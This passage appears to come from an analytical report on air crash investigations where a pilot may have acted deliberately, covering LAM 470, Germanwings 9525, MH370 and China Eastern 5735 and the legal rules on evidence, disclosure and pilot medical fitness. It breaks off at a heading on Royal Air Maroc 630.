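The investigators had little evidence of motive. The captain had been separated from his wife for almost ten years but not divorced, his son had died a year earlier in a car crash, a suspected suicide, and his youngest daughter had recently had heart surgery. Such troubles cause distress, but most people who have them harm nobody. The investigators asked Mozambique for details of his finances and insurance but did not get them before they finished, according to Club of Mozambique. The remains were too badly damaged for toxicology tests.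 Two anonymous sources told the website The Aviation Herald that the captain had asked to be excused from flying that day and that the airline had refused. If true, this might be the most useful fact in the case for preventing another crash, but the investigators did not confirm it.

### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015 Germanwings Flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The main source is the BEA's *Final Report* (2016).

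The captain left the cockpit soon after the aircraft reached its cruising altitude. Less than half a minute after the door closed, the selected altitude changed from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest setting an A320 accepts. During the descent, which took about ten minutes, the co-pilot changed the target speed repeatedly, eventually to the maximum, and ignored eleven calls from the Marseille control centre. The recorder picked up one buzz from the door keypad, four calls on the cabin interphone, knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened and, near the end, violent blows.

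The BEA could be more definite than the Namibian investigators about who was at the controls and whether he was alive. The recording picked up one person breathing until seven seconds before the impact. Investigators concluded that it was the co-pilot because the breathing could at times be heard while the captain was talking, and it disappeared while the co-pilot was eating with the microphone out of the way.

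The BEA's evidence that the co-pilot kept the cockpit door locked is indirect. A crew member can enter an emergency code on the keypad outside, which unlocks the door after 15 seconds unless the pilot inside moves a switch to "lock". Moving it to "lock" also disables the keypad for five minutes. The BEA recorded cockpit noises on a test flight in a similar A320 to help it recognise the sound of the switch on the accident recording, but it could not identify it with confidence. It therefore relied on the facts that the co-pilot was conscious, heard the requests to enter and never let anyone in.

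The data recorder also held data from that morning's outbound flight. The captain had left the cockpit on that flight too. While the aircraft was descending on a controller's instruction, the selected altitude changed to 100 feet for three seconds. A minute and a half later it changed to 100 feet again and stayed there for most of the next two minutes, returning to a normal setting two seconds before the captain buzzed to come in. Nobody noticed, because the autopilot was in a mode in which these changes did not affect the descent, and French controllers' screens did not yet display the selected altitude. The BEA wrote that the actions "may be interpreted as a rehearsal for suicide".

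### What European law required of the BEA

Investigations in the European Union follow the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), which applies directly in every member state and puts much of Annex 13 into binding law. Its preamble asks for a balance between preventing accidents and administering justice. Article 12 contains the working rules, in three paragraphs:

- **Custody and access (12(1)).** When there is also a judicial investigation, the safety investigator keeps custody of the recorders and physical evidence, and a court official may accompany them. If the judicial authority has seized something, the investigator must still have immediate and unlimited access to it.
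- **Unlawful interference (12(2)).** As under Annex 13, the investigator must report any suspicion immediately. He must also share the relevant information with the competent authorities, but the safety authority may continue its own investigation.
- **Advance arrangements (12(3)).** Member states must ensure that the safety authority and the judicial authorities agree beforehand on access to the site, evidence, exchange of information and the settling of disputes.

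In Europe, suspicion of a crime creates a duty to share information, but the safety and criminal inquiries each keep their own powers. Under the American rule adopted after TWA 800, the Attorney General can transfer priority from the NTSB to the FBI.

France's version is the BEA's *Advance Arrangement Relating to Air Safety Investigations*, signed with the Ministry of Justice six months before the Germanwings crash. Anything of interest to the criminal inquiry goes under judicial seal and remains under seal even in the BEA's laboratory. The magistrate therefore keeps legal control over the evidence, and breaking a seal without permission is an offence. But the police must always give the BEA physical custody of the flight recorders, and the BEA may also take any other part it needs and keep it until the tests are finished, within a reasonable time.

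The arrangement is most detailed on tests that could destroy evidence. If the BEA wants to cut open a sealed part, the magistrate has 14 days to reply, and no reply counts as consent. The BEA can overrule an objection. A magistrate who wants such a test must first give the BEA 14 days to claim the part. The magistrate has the final decision only over bodies, and may refuse a BEA request for an autopsy.

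The French judicial and technical inquiries seem to have worked together fairly well in the Germanwings case, although Jeziorski reported that the French air and space academy once called the relationship between such inquiries "dysfunctional". The BEA received the voice recorder under seal the day after the crash. After listening to it, investigators suspected unlawful interference, informed the judicial authorities and decided to continue their investigation. The judicial authorities later supplied toxicology results, which the BEA had no power to obtain alone, showing two antidepressants and a sleeping drug in the co-pilot's remains.

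### The announcement two days after the crash

Sharing the recording also allowed criminal investigators to announce findings from it. On the night of 25 March, the *New York Times* reported, citing an unnamed official, that one pilot had been locked out of the cockpit. The next day, the Marseille prosecutor, Brice Robin, told a press conference that the co-pilot, whom he named as Andreas Lubitz, had deliberately refused to open the door and had started the descent.

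Pilots' associations objected strongly. The European Cockpit Association said that the leak broke the international rules protecting cockpit recordings and that prosecutors seemed to be displacing the technical investigators. The evidence was also incomplete when Robin spoke. Searchers found the flight data recorder a week later, on 2 April.

There were good arguments for speaking publicly, however. The leak had already happened, and French law lets a prosecutor publish objective facts to stop the spread of partial or inaccurate information. Families wanted to know how their relatives had died. Other airlines needed the information more urgently, because any of them could have a pilot alone in a locked cockpit that same day. Several changed their procedures within hours, and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's aviation regulator, issued advice on 27 March. The BEA's preliminary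 report, which also called the co-pilot's action intentional, did not appear until 6 May.

Robin turned out to be right, but the TWA 800 investigation shows how easily he could have been wrong. There too, officials had strong early evidence of a crime, and the FBI came close to announcing a bomb that did not exist. Airlines needed to know only that one pilot had been alone, that the door had stayed shut and that somebody had apparently commanded the descent. The BEA could have published those facts on 26 March without naming anyone or drawing a conclusion about intent. If safety authorities stay silent for six weeks in such cases, prosecutors and leakers will probably inform the public instead.

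### "Deliberate and planned"

In its statement of cause, the BEA attributed the crash to "the deliberate and planned action of the co-pilot who decided to commit suicide". It also said that the medical certification system, especially its reliance on pilots to report their own illnesses, had failed to stop him from flying.

The evidence that the co-pilot acted deliberately is very strong. He chose an altitude below the mountains, kept altering the speed and could be heard breathing normally while people hammered on the door. The evidence that he "planned" it is weaker. It rests mainly on the previous flight, which the BEA said only "may" have been a rehearsal, a qualifier it dropped in its conclusions. The findings also state plainly that he had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, although the experts could not agree on an unambiguous diagnosis, partly because his relatives and private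 doctors declined to be interviewed. ICAO's manual warns investigators against this kind of shift from tentative to certain. The shift does not undermine the main finding, but the co-pilot is not alive to respond, and his father publicly disputed the account of his mental state in 2017.

### What the finding of suicide made possible

Once the BEA had established that the co-pilot was ill and meant to crash, it could ask why he was still flying. He had had severe depression in 2008 and 2009, and his medical certificate would become invalid if he relapsed. In December 2014 he began consulting doctors about his eyesight and sleep. Two weeks before the crash, one of them diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. On the day of the crash he was officially on sick leave, but he had not sent the sick note to Germanwings. No doctor had told the airline or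 any authority.

The Germanwings co-pilot had financial reasons to hide his illness. He had borrowed about €41,000 towards his training. If he became permanently unfit to fly, the company's insurance would pay him a single sum of about €59,000, roughly the cost of that training, and nothing for lost income. His doctors also had reason to stay silent, because a doctor who breaks confidentiality in Germany can face up to a year in prison. The criminal code excuses someone who acts to avert an "imminent danger", but does not define the term. Canada, Israel and Norway, by contrast, require doctors to report pilots who are dangerously unfit.

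The BEA made eleven recommendations:

| Problem | What the BEA asked for | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots with a psychiatric history get only routine checks | Defined follow-up, which may include psychiatric evaluation | EASA |
| Little data on pilots who become incapacitated in flight | Routine analysis of such events (two recommendations) | EASA |
| A pilot who reports an illness may lose income and career | Measures to soften the loss (two) | EASA, IATA |
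| Depressed pilots avoid treatment or hide it | Rules for flying on antidepressants under supervision | EASA |
| Doctors do not know when they may report a patient | Clear rules and legal protection (four) | World Health Organization, European Commission, German transport ministry and medical association |
| Pilots fear the stigma of asking for help | Confidential support groups run by fellow pilots | EASA |

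The BEA insisted that regulators treat these recommendations as one package, because carrying out only some of them could do harm. For instance, if doctors had to report sick pilots but those pilots still lost their livelihoods, more pilots would avoid doctors.

It also questioned the arithmetic behind medical certification. Regulators traditionally accept a pilot whose risk of sudden incapacitation is up to 1% a year. A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so this is about one in a million per hour. Perhaps a tenth of a flight is critical enough for a collapse to threaten the aircraft, and in about one such case in a hundred the other pilot would fail to take over. Multiplying these gives

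1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000,

or one crash per billion flying hours. But a second pilot who is locked out cannot take over, so the factor of 1/100 disappears. The BEA concluded that for illnesses that might lead a pilot to crash on purpose, the acceptable risk should be at most 0.01% a year. It admitted that this target might be out of reach, since psychiatrists cannot predict sudden psychosis and a determined patient can hide his symptoms.

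The LAM investigators made six recommendations, which covered cockpit doors, cameras, aircraft tracking and having two people in the cockpit. Unlike the BEA's, none dealt with pilots' mental health. The BEA's fuller account of intent explains only part of this difference, because the BEA also had medical records that the Namibian investigators lacked. In July 2015, before the BEA published its final report, an EASA task force used the preliminary findings to propose psychological assessment, support programmes and a better balance between medical confidentiality and public safety. EU rules adopted in 2018 have required airlines since February 2021 to assess pilots psychologically before they start flying passengers and to give them access to a support programme. Medical secrecy was harder to change because it is mostly governed by national criminal law.

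### Two people in the cockpit

On 27 March 2015, EASA advised airlines to keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or find an equivalent safeguard. When one pilot left, a flight attendant would usually come in. The attendant could open the door, and the BEA thought another person's presence might also interrupt a suicidal pilot's narrowed thinking.

It did not expect the rule to stop every attempt. The captain of a Royal Air Maroc flight in 1994 and the captain of a Japan Airlines flight in 1982 had both crashed their aircraft with a co-pilot beside them. German pilots' and cabin crew unions wanted to abolish the rule, and it also created a security risk by letting another person into the cockpit. In 2016 EASA relaxed its advice and let each airline decide based on its own risk assessment. Lufthansa and its sister airlines, including Germanwings, dropped the rule in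 2017, arguing that it did not make flights safer and that the extra movement through the cockpit door created risks.

Pilot suicides on airliners are too rare for accident statistics to settle this. But EASA's task force found that many airlines had used the rule for years without reporting any problems, and American regulators knew of none either. The known drawbacks of keeping it therefore seem small, though its benefit is uncertain.

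The BEA also considered changing the cockpit door. A fingerprint reader, or a key carried by the pilot who leaves, would let that pilot back in, but a hijacker might exploit either. The BEA judged hijacking the greater threat and made no recommendation on the door's design.

### Whether LAM 470 could have served as a warning

The final report on LAM 470 came out more than a year after the Germanwings crash, which killed 150 people. The delay probably mattered less than it seems. News reports in December 2013 had already described how the captain had apparently locked out his colleague and flown into the ground. The interim report of December 2014, published almost four months before the Germanwings crash, gave the altitude settings, described the banging on the door, and raised the issue of threats from "both sides of the cockpit door". It made no formal recommendations, and European regulators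 did not require or recommend a second person in the cockpit in response. EASA recommended one three days after the Germanwings crash.

Medical reform could not have come in time to prevent the Germanwings crash. Even after a crash in Europe, the EU took more than three years to adopt its new rules and almost three more to apply them. The two-person rule is the only measure that airlines could realistically have adopted by March 2015. It would have put a flight attendant in the Germanwings cockpit during the ten-minute descent, who could have let the captain in by turning a handle. The co-pilot might have used force, or put the plane into a dive too steep to leave time to open the door. The attendant's presence might also have deterred him, since on both flights that day he touched the altitude selector only when he was alone.

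The LAM crash is a reason for caution about relying on a rule that two people must be in the cockpit. The airline's operations manual already contained this rule, but the crew did not follow it, and the Namibian investigators listed that lapse as the contributing factor in the crash.

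## MH370: when intent cannot be determined

Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370, a Boeing 777 flying from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing, disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. Searchers have never found the main wreckage or either flight recorder. Investigators had only radar tracks, a few satellite signals and some debris from beaches, with no cockpit recording like the one that captured the Germanwings co-pilot's breathing. They concluded that somebody had probably steered the aircraft off its route, but they could not establish who had done so or why.

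Malaysia was responsible for the safety investigation as the State of Registry, and Australia agreed to lead the search of the southern Indian Ocean, according to the ATSB's *MH370 operational search reports*. The Malaysian police ran a criminal inquiry. Slides by the Malaysian ICAO Annex 13 Safety Investigation Team for MH370 describe the safety investigation, search and criminal inquiry as separate but sharing information. The team's *Safety Investigation Report* (2018), written with accredited representatives from seven countries, sets out the evidence.

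### What radar and satellite recorded

| Malaysian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:42 | The aircraft takes off |
| 01:07 | It sends its last automatic data report |
| 01:19 | The captain makes the last radio call |
| 01:21 | The transponder symbol disappears from controllers' screens |
| 01:52 | The aircraft passes south of Penang, where a mast detects the first officer's phone |
| 02:22 | Military radar loses the aircraft |
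| 02:25 | The satellite terminal on board logs on again |
| 08:11 | The terminal answers its last routine check |
| 08:19 | It logs on for the last time |
| 09:15 | It does not answer |

The transponder signal disappeared less than two minutes after Malaysian controllers told the crew to contact Ho Chi Minh City. Military radar, which detects reflected signals and needs no transponder, continued to show the aircraft as it turned left, flew back across the Malay Peninsula, rounded Penang and headed north-west.

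The turn back took about 2 minutes 10 seconds, and the team tried six times to reproduce it in a simulator. The autopilot limits a 777's bank to about 25 degrees, and its quickest completed turn took just over three minutes. A pilot flying by hand at 30 to 32 degrees levelled the wings after 2 minutes 10 seconds, but needed another half minute to reach the point where the recorded turn ended. The team concluded that somebody had probably flown the turn manually, and that one pilot could have done it alone. The match is imperfect and depends on positions from military radar. The team used only the positions because some of the radar's heights and speeds were impossible for a 777.

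The satellite terminal had been off for between 22 and 78 minutes when it logged on at 02:25. It had most likely lost electrical power, since logging off from the cockpit would have left a record on the ground. The automatic data reports never resumed. A pilot can switch these reports off from a cockpit display, and that setting stays in place after a power cut, but a computer fault could also have stopped them.

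### How a signal becomes an arc

After the terminal logged on again, a ground station in Perth checked roughly every hour whether it was still connected. The time each reply took showed how far the aircraft was from the satellite, but not its position. Radio waves travel about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal had to travel both ways, so each extra millisecond meant the aircraft was about 150 kilometres further away. The points on the Earth's surface at a given distance from the satellite form a ring. Analysts discarded the parts of each ring that the aircraft could not have reached, which left an arc. Five replies and the two log-ons gave seven arcs. Small shifts in the signals' frequency, caused by the relative motion of the aircraft and satellite, indicated that the aircraft had flown south.

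The seventh arc probably marks the point where the fuel ran out. When both engines stop, a small generator in the tail starts automatically. It could have run for about 14 minutes on the fuel left in the pipes and tank, long enough for the terminal to restart and log on at 08:19.

The last two transmissions were less than ten seconds apart, but their frequencies differ by more than 100 hertz. A change of 100 feet per minute in vertical speed shifts the frequency by about 2 hertz, so if descent explains the whole difference, the aircraft's rate of descent increased by more than 5,000 feet per minute in those few seconds. But the terminal's oscillator also drifts as it warms up after a power cut, and the Malaysian team would not say whether descent, drift or both caused the difference.

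### Why the searchers had to assume more

The Australian searchers had to make an assumption about how the flight ended, because they had to decide where to send ships. A 777 without fuel and with nobody at the controls would probably come down close to the seventh arc. A pilot could glide it about 100 nautical miles, which would make the search area several times wider.

In its first search report in June 2014, the ATSB assumed that the crew were unresponsive during the final southward leg, perhaps from lack of oxygen. This assumption best fitted a long, steady flight without communication. The ATSB said that it had made the assumption only to define a search area and that the accident investigators were responsible for determining the cause. It later interpreted the last two transmissions as signs of an increasingly steep descent. A recovered wing flap also supported the assumption because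 its damage suggested that nobody had extended the flaps for a ditching.

The searchers assumed that the crew was unresponsive at 08:19. That is compatible with almost any account of who turned the aircraft round seven hours earlier, because a pilot who meant to die could have been dead or unconscious by then, as could a crew overcome by smoke. The assumption is therefore not a finding that the disappearance was accidental, though people have often cited it as one.

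Australia, Malaysia and China suspended the first underwater search in January 2017 after ships had scanned more than 120,000 square kilometres. Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company, searched further north in 2018 and also found nothing. Together, the two searches covered close to 200,000 square kilometres, according to the ATSB's *MH370 search overview*. Their failure to find the aircraft does not show whether it lies further along the arc, or further from the arc because somebody was flying at the end.

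### The debris

The Malaysian team considered 27 pieces of debris significant enough to examine. It confirmed that three came from MH370: a flaperon (a control surface on the wing) from Réunion, and parts of two flaps from Tanzania and Mauritius. It was almost certain that seven more did. The pieces tested had no traces of explosive. Two pieces almost certainly came from inside the cabin, so the aircraft had probably broken up, but the team could not tell whether this happened in the air or on hitting the water. A French investigating judge had barnacles on the flaperon analysed, so the flaperon was evidence in both safety and judicial inquiries.

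### The captain and his flight simulator

The captain was 53 and had more than 18,000 flying hours. He was training the first officer, who was new to the 777. Investigators found no disciplinary problems, money troubles, conflict between the pilots or recent change in behaviour. They compared airport camera footage of the captain that night with footage from three earlier trips and saw no difference. His voice on the radio showed no sign of stress. He did not read back the new radio frequency in his last call, which was incorrect procedure, but this lapse is common, so little can be concluded from it.

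The captain had broken a vertebra in a paragliding accident in 2007 and took painkillers irregularly. The investigation team found no record of psychiatric treatment, but the airline's medical centre did not hold all his records from private clinics. The Germanwings co-pilot had kept his recent treatment from his airline, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence of good mental health.

Much of this information came from the police, who had interviewed relatives, doctors and colleagues and obtained financial records. They also seized the captain's home flight simulator. Among more than 2,700 coordinates on it, mostly game defaults, they found seven that someone had entered manually. When joined, the seven form a path from Kuala Lumpur through the Andaman Sea to the southern Indian Ocean. These coordinates were in a file dated 3 February 2014, about five weeks before the flight.

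The police could not tell whether the points came from one simulated flight or several. They reported finding no route similar to MH370's and nothing unusual beyond game-playing. The ATSB gave the data more weight. Its final search report, in October 2017, described a simulated flight that went up the Strait of Malacca and then turned left into the southern Indian Ocean. The ATSB considered this similar enough to MH370's route to examine what a controlled glide or ditching would mean for the search area.

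The Malaysian team described the simulator data in the factual section of its report but did not discuss them in its analysis of the crew or in its findings. This is the report's most serious omission. If the seven points belong to one flight, they are considerably more likely to appear on the computer of a captain who planned this route than on an innocent enthusiast's, but if they come from separate sessions, they may mean very little. The team could have explained this uncertainty and said how much weight it gave the data.

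### What the team concluded

The investigation team concluded that it was "unable to determine the real cause for the disappearance of MH370". It did find that the change in flight path "likely resulted from manual inputs". It also thought it more likely that somebody had turned off the communication systems or interrupted their power, "whether with intent or otherwise", than that the systems had failed. The team could not identify a plausible failure that would explain the flight, but could not rule one out without the wreckage. Nor could it exclude "intervention by a third party".

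The investigation team could not exclude the involvement of a third party, meaning someone other than the pilots. It had no positive evidence of one, and none of the cabin crew had trained as a pilot. But the team studied only the crew's backgrounds, not those of the 227 passengers, two of whom were travelling on stolen passports. The uncertainty is therefore partly a result of how the team and the police divided the work.

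In the ladder of wordings described earlier, "manual inputs" partly answers whether someone acted but leaves open whether the act was deliberate. Some readers missed this distinction. Werfelman (2018), in *'Manual Inputs'*, wrote that investigators thought the departure from the route was likely intentional. Flying's *Malaysian Government Releases Report on Malaysia Airlines Flight 370* described the evidence as "irresistibly pointing" to unlawful interference, a phrase absent from the report's findings and conclusion. Malay Mail (2018) kept closer to the report's wording.

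### The case that a pilot did it

The transponder signal was lost at the boundary between two control centres, where an airline pilot would know that each centre could assume the other was watching the aircraft. The transponders had separate power supplies with backups, and at least one supply was probably still working, so a single electrical failure does not explain the signal loss well. Somebody then flew a steep turn by hand, passed airports at Kota Bharu and Penang where a crew in trouble could have landed, and made at least two more turns, but nobody sent a distress call.

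A mechanical explanation requires a fault that silenced the transponder and radios but left the engines, navigation data and probably the autopilot working for more than six hours. It must also account for the satellite terminal losing power and recovering it. A fire might disable several systems at once, but one that severe would probably not have let the aircraft fly on until it ran out of fuel. The investigation team tested one much-discussed source of fire, lithium batteries stored near a cargo of mangosteens, and ruled it out as the cause.

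If somebody diverted the aircraft, the captain is the most obvious candidate. He had the skill and the authority, he could have found a reason to send the first officer out of the cockpit, and his home flight simulator contained points leading to the southern Indian Ocean, where the aircraft is believed to have crashed.

### The case for leaving the finding open

All of this evidence is indirect, and the most useful evidence is missing. Investigators recovered only a few parts of the wings, engines and cabin, so they can conclude little from having found no fault. They could not exclude an oxygen leak, for instance, which can feed a cockpit fire. A crew facing smoke might well fly a steep turn back by hand before using the radio. That would explain the first turn much better than the later ones.

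Even if the diversion was deliberate, the radar and satellite data do not identify who was responsible. The first officer was also a qualified pilot, and an intruder could have forced either man to fly. In the SilkAir 185 case, investigators at least knew when each recorder had stopped and who had been in the cockpit shortly before. The case against the MH370 captain rests on his opportunity, his skill and a simulator file of uncertain meaning, and there is no evidence of motive.

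The team was right not to name him. Its wording on whether the diversion was deliberate is harder to defend, because it had already found human action more likely than a fault, and no innocent explanation accounts for the whole sequence of turns. It could have written that somebody had probably diverted the aircraft on purpose, stated how confident it was, and added that it could not identify the person. That finding would not have settled how the flight ended.

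### Safety lessons without a cause

Few of the report's 19 recommendations depend on why the aircraft turned. The clearest failures were on the ground. MH370 was due at the handover point at 01:22. Ho Chi Minh City's controllers should have raised the alarm within five minutes of that time, but they did not ask about the aircraft until 01:39. Kuala Lumpur's controllers then relied on the airline's tracking display, which wrongly placed the aircraft over Cambodia. They should have declared a distress phase, the highest level of alert, by 02:27, but none was declared until 06:32. The Malaysian military had seen the aircraft cross the peninsula but did not intercept it because they judged it friendly. The recommendations included refresher training, emergency checklists for controllers and better coordination with the military.

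The team recommended in April 2014, before its final report, that ICAO study real-time tracking of airliners. ICAO has since required airlines to track large passenger aircraft at least every 15 minutes over oceans where controllers do not receive their positions that often. It also required new airliners to transmit their position every minute when in distress. This rule was originally for aircraft built from 2021, but ICAO later postponed the date.

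The team also found that the battery in the data recorder's underwater beacon had expired in December 2012. Staff had failed to log a replacement recorder in the maintenance computer in 2008, so the system never flagged the battery for replacement. Emergency radio beacons produced an effective signal in only 39 of 173 accidents over 30 years involving aircraft that carried them. The team asked ICAO to find better ways of locating aircraft that crash into water.

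Three recommendations dealt with crew health, including one that the airline collect pilots' medical records from all its approved clinics. The team could make them without finding that either pilot was ill, because incomplete records were a risk either way.

### The renewed search and the rule on reopening

Ocean Infinity resumed its search on 6 December 2026, as Xinhua's *Malaysia confirms resumption of search for MH370 wreckage* (2026) reported the next day. It plans to work intermittently for 60 days in total. It has about 7,429 square kilometres left to cover under a contract that runs until 30 June 2027. The company will receive $70 million if it finds the wreckage and nothing otherwise, according to Inquisitr's *MH370 search resumes more than 12 years after plane vanished with* (2026).

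Lawsuits over MH370 have gone ahead even though the main wreckage has not been found. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, which has replaced the Warsaw rules on most international routes, an airline must compensate for a passenger's death up to a set amount without proof of fault. Above that amount, it is liable unless it proves that it was not negligent or that a third party was solely to blame. Unlike the families of SilkAir's passengers, the MH370 families therefore do not have to prove that a pilot acted deliberately. American courts dismissed lawsuits over MH370 because they considered Malaysia a more suitable place to hear them, and an appeals court upheld the dismissals in 2020. In December 2025 a Beijing court ordered Malaysia Airlines to pay about 2.9 million yuan in each of eight cases, while 23 others were still pending.

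Finding the aircraft could also revive the safety investigation. Paragraph 5.13 of ICAO's Annex 13 requires Malaysia, as the state that conducted the investigation, to reopen it if new and significant evidence appears. Under a note to the rule, however, the discovery of a missing aircraft only allows the state to consider reopening. Malaysia might therefore have some discretion if searchers found only wreckage, but readable recorders would clearly meet the requirement. The Malaysian team has also said that credible new evidence would reopen the case.

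The data recorder should cover the whole flight, including the turn back and any switches it monitored. The voice recorder would be less useful for determining intent, because it kept only the last two hours and had probably recorded over the diversion long before the fuel ran out. It might still show whether anyone was conscious in the cockpit at the end. ICAO now requires new large airliners to carry voice recorders that keep 25 hours.

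## China Eastern 5735 and why states hesitate to publish

China Eastern Flight 5735, a Boeing 737-800 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou, dived from 29,000 feet into a hillside on 21 March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. China's investigators have had data from both of its recorders since that year but have published almost nothing about them, whereas Malaysia's investigators published a long report on MH370 without ever having its recorders. Most of what the public knows about the cause of the China Eastern crash comes from American documents that a Chinese citizen obtained in 2026.

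### Four years of short statements

*Fuel Switches in the Cutoff Position on China Eastern flight 5735*, an article on the aviation safety blog Fear of Landing, is one of the fullest accounts. Three pilots were in the cockpit: a captain with 6,709 flying hours, a first officer with 31,769 hours who was also an instructor, and a second officer with 556 hours who was observing. At 14:20 controllers noticed the aircraft descending rapidly and called it, but nobody answered. Tracking signals showed the aircraft falling to about 7,400 feet, climbing briefly to about 8,600 feet and then diving again.

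China led the safety investigation as the State of Occurrence. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) conducted it, even though the CAAC is also the country's aviation regulator and Annex 13 requires investigators to be independent. In its preliminary report of 20 April 2022, the CAAC found nothing abnormal in the aircraft's maintenance, the crew's qualifications, the weather or the radio calls before the dive. On the first anniversary of the crash, it added only that the accident was "very complicated and extremely rare". In a longer statement in March 2024, the CAAC still gave no cause. It reported no faults in the aircraft before take-off and said the crew had been rested and had passed their health checks.

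The CAAC did not issue the required anniversary statement in 2025 or 2026. In May 2025 it refused a citizen's request for information because disclosure could "endanger national security and social stability", according to Insurance Business' *Chinese authorities accused of cover-up over China Eastern crash*, which cites The Times. The refusal letter circulated on Chinese social media, but at least one news organisation could not confirm it was genuine.

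The anniversary statements left out the most important evidence, which was that the fuel switches of both engines had been moved. CAAC engineers had worked with the NTSB on the damaged recorders, so the CAAC must have known this by 1 July 2022, the date of the NTSB's report on that work. It may have known earlier, because the NTSB's file of validated flight data is dated 14 April 2022, six days before the preliminary report.

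### What the flight data show

The NTSB took part in the investigation, as it had for SilkAir 185, because the aircraft was American-built. In January 2026, a Chinese citizen requested the NTSB's records under the US Freedom of Information Act. The agency sent records on 29 April and posted the recorder report on its website on 1 May, which is why news stories give both dates. It released 1,959 of the 2,818 relevant pages it found under docket DCA22WA102, according to Fliegerfaust's *China Eastern MU5735*, an article on another aviation blog. It withheld the rest as commercially sensitive, private or part of internal deliberations.

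The aircraft was cruising normally at 29,000 feet when both fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff" at almost the same moment. The autopilot disengaged and the engines slowed. About three seconds after the cutoff, somebody pushed the control column forward. The nose dropped to as much as 40 degrees below level and the aircraft rolled through at least one full turn, while the control wheels swung back and forth. As the engines ran down, their generators stopped supplying power. The flight data recorder has no battery, so it stopped near 26,000 feet.

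The exact timing is less certain. Most accounts put the cutoff 23 seconds before the end of the recording, but a plot in *MU5735 FDR Data Explorer*, by the pseudonymous analyst nemonominem, puts it at about 18. The impact also destroyed one of the recorder's six memory chips. *Data Guide*, also by nemonominem, explains that this left a gap of about 1.3 seconds after every 6.5 seconds of data. These uncertainties don't affect the order of the main events.

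The engines slowed only after both fuel switches had moved to cutoff, which makes an engine failure very unlikely. A pilot trying to restart two failed engines would also begin by moving both switches to cutoff, but the engines would already have slowed. A pilot has to pull each switch out before it will move, so an accidental knock is a poor explanation, and there is no sign that anyone moved the switches back. A crew that has lost both engines needs to lower the nose only a few degrees to keep up speed and has no reason to roll the aircraft over. Chen and Broderick, in *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash*, report that the NTSB's analysis identified no technical fault that would explain the crash.

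The NTSB did not call the crash deliberate. Its text describes the switches and the loss of power but gives no probable cause, and the control movements appear only in its graphs. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, thinks the wheel's back-and-forth movement in those graphs suggests two people fighting for control. John Cox, a safety consultant and retired airline pilot, agrees that the fuel cutoff came from the cockpit but told the New York Times that the evidence for a struggle is "not overwhelming or totally conclusive". The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the article as *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash*.

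Cox's caution is justified. The two pilots' wheels move together, so the data could look similar whether two people were fighting over the controls or one was moving them erratically. The brief climb later in the dive is also ambiguous. Somebody may have pulled the nose up, but an aircraft trimmed for level flight also tends to pitch up without pilot input as it gains speed.

The released data are strong evidence that a person in the cockpit shut off the fuel and put the aircraft into a dive, and fairly strong evidence that this person meant to crash. They do not show whether it was one of the three pilots, or which one, and they contain nothing about motive. The rumours about individual pilots that have circulated since 2022 rest on second-hand accounts.

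### Why there is no cockpit audio

The cockpit voice recorder might show who acted. Its battery can power it for at least ten minutes after the generators fail, and the descent took about three minutes, so it probably recorded everything up to the impact. The first download produced only stutters and digital noise. NTSB engineers traced the fault to broken connections in the memory and straightened bent pins one at a time under a microscope. They then recovered all four channels and rated their quality "excellent".

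The NTSB gave the audio to the CAAC and says it kept no copy. Fear of Landing describes this as normal practice when the NTSB helps another country, but Demaneuf, in *China Eastern Airlines Flight MU5735*, a review of the released files, found it hard to understand why the engineers would keep no copy after so much effort. The agency did keep its working files from the data recorder, in case the CAAC needed help with the final report. American law forbids the NTSB to release any cockpit voice recording, according to the NTSB's *Exemptions & Filing a FOIA Appeal*, so a copy would have made little difference to the public. The NTSB can release a transcript in some circumstances, but in this case the decision belongs to China, the Associated Press reported in the San Mateo Daily Journal.

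### How American law allowed the release

Annex 13 bars a country assisting an investigation from disclosing its progress or findings without the consent of the country leading it (5.26). It also bars countries from releasing documents obtained during the investigation without that consent, unless the leading country has already published them (6.2). Neither rule expires, so if the leading country never publishes, the others are supposed to stay silent indefinitely.

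Under U.S. law (section 1114(f) of title 49, which FindLaw reproduces), the NTSB may not disclose records of its part in a foreign investigation until the leading country issues its final report or two years have passed since the accident, whichever comes first. After that, the NTSB "shall release" them. Congress added the rule at the NTSB's request, and a 1996 U.S. Senate committee report described it as a "temporary deferral" of information requests. For Flight 5735, the two years ended on 21 March 2024. Demaneuf found a discussion of the two-year limit dated the day before, so the NTSB knew it was about to expire. The records stayed unpublished for another two years, until somebody asked for them.

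The American law and the Annex conflict, but each has a reasonable purpose. If assisting countries published whatever they learned, some governments would stop sending damaged recorders to Washington, and investigators might lose data that nobody else could recover. But a permanent veto lets one government keep evidence from every other airline and regulator. Two years is a sensible compromise, since it is twice ICAO's target for a final report.

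### State airlines, liability and insurance

China Eastern is one of China's four major state-owned airlines, so the government would be publishing a damaging finding about its own company. Earlier cases partly support this explanation. France found suicide in the crash of a German airline's plane, and Namibia attributed the crash of a plane from LAM, a Mozambican airline, to its captain. When the NTSB attributed the EgyptAir 990 crash to a pilot, Egypt rejected the conclusion. But Indonesia found no cause for the SilkAir crash even though none of its own airlines was involved, so the involvement of a national airline is at most part of the explanation.

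Liability is a weaker explanation. How much SilkAir owed depended on whether a pilot was to blame, but the treaties that govern such claims cover only international journeys, and Flight 5735 was domestic. According to Fliegerfaust, the families have received compensation but no explanation of the crash. A finding that a pilot had acted deliberately might lead to further claims, for instance over medical checks, but there is no public evidence that this worried the CAAC.

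Airlines usually buy one insurance policy for ordinary accidents and another for war, hijacking and malicious acts. Calling a crash deliberate may move the loss from one group of insurers to another. Insurers therefore have a reason to argue about the cause, but a government has much less reason to withhold it.

### Royal Air Maroc 630 and the stigma of suicide

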